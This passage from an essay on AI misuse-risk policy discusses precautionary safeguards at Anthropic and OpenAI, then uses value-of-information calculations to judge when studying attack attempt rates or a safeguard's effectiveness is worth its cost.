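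Companies have tended to add safeguards when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, including biological ones. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies justified these decisions by what the model might be able to do, which avoids the question of how many people would try. In a 2024 post that Righetti cites, OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to turn quantitative test results into a well-calibrated threshold for risk.

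A company can apply a precautionary rule quickly and without agreement on the attempt rate. But the rule doesn't show how much a safeguard is worth or when the company has spent enough. That requires comparing the cost with the harm prevented, at least roughly. Righetti presents his estimates as one input to such decisions and doesn't make the decisions himself.

### When a better estimate is worth paying for

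A study is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of knowing the result before choosing the value of information:

value of information = expected result if we choose after the study − expected result if we choose now

The safeguard described earlier, which halves the deaths AI adds by helping STEM graduates in the laboratory, is worth about $43 billion a year at Righetti's central attempt rate and $4.3 billion at the bottom of his range. If the two rates are equally likely, the average benefit is about $24 billion. The table shows the value of knowing the true rate before deciding.

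| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Best choice now | Best choice if the rate is low | Best choice if the rate is high | Value of knowing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Nothing |
| $20 billion | Adopt | Reject | Adopt | $7.9 billion a year |
| $30 billion | Reject | Reject | Adopt | $6.5 billion a year |
| $50 billion | Reject | Reject | Reject | Nothing |

If the safeguard costs $20 billion, adopting it without a study has a 50% chance of wasting $15.7 billion. Knowing the attempt rate would avoid that loss, so the knowledge is worth half that amount, or about $7.9 billion. The value of measuring the attempt rate depends on the safeguard's cost, even though the rate is equally uncertain in every row.

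No real study would reveal the rate with certainty. If a study of the $20 billion safeguard gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth $4 billion a year, about half as much as a study that was always right. At 60%, it would be worth only about $0.1 billion a year. Below about 59%, it would be worth nothing, because even a "low" result would leave enough chance of a high rate to justify the safeguard.

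Brown and Cox make the same point about their two attack plans. More research might show that plan B has a 40% or an 80% chance of success instead of 60%, and that plan A has a 25% or a 35% chance instead of 30%. The predictions would be more accurate, but the research would have no value for this decision because the attacker would still prefer B and the defender would still protect against it.

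It can therefore make sense to study an input that is already fairly well known. Suppose a government can afford one of two safeguards, each costing $1 billion a year. The first prevents 50% of the deaths that AI adds. The second is newer and equally likely to prevent 30% or 60%. The attempt rate could be anywhere in Righetti's range.

The attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of 100, but knowing it would not change the decision. A higher rate increases the value of both safeguards in the same proportion, so the first remains better on average (50% compared with 45%). Even at the lowest rate, the first safeguard is worth about $4.3 billion, well above its cost.

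The effect of the newer safeguard is uncertain only by a factor of two. But a study that determined this effect would have a 50% chance of showing that the newer safeguard is better, in which case switching to it would prevent another 10% of the added deaths. At the central attempt rate, preventing all the added deaths would be worth about $87 billion a year, so the study is worth half of 10% of that, or about $4.3 billion a year. At the lowest attempt rate, the study is still worth about $430 million.

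The cost and speed of the research matter too. The government could test the newer safeguard by paying people to try to get past it, and would have useful results within months. To measure the attempt rate, it would have to find past plots, most of which left no trace, or wait for new ones.
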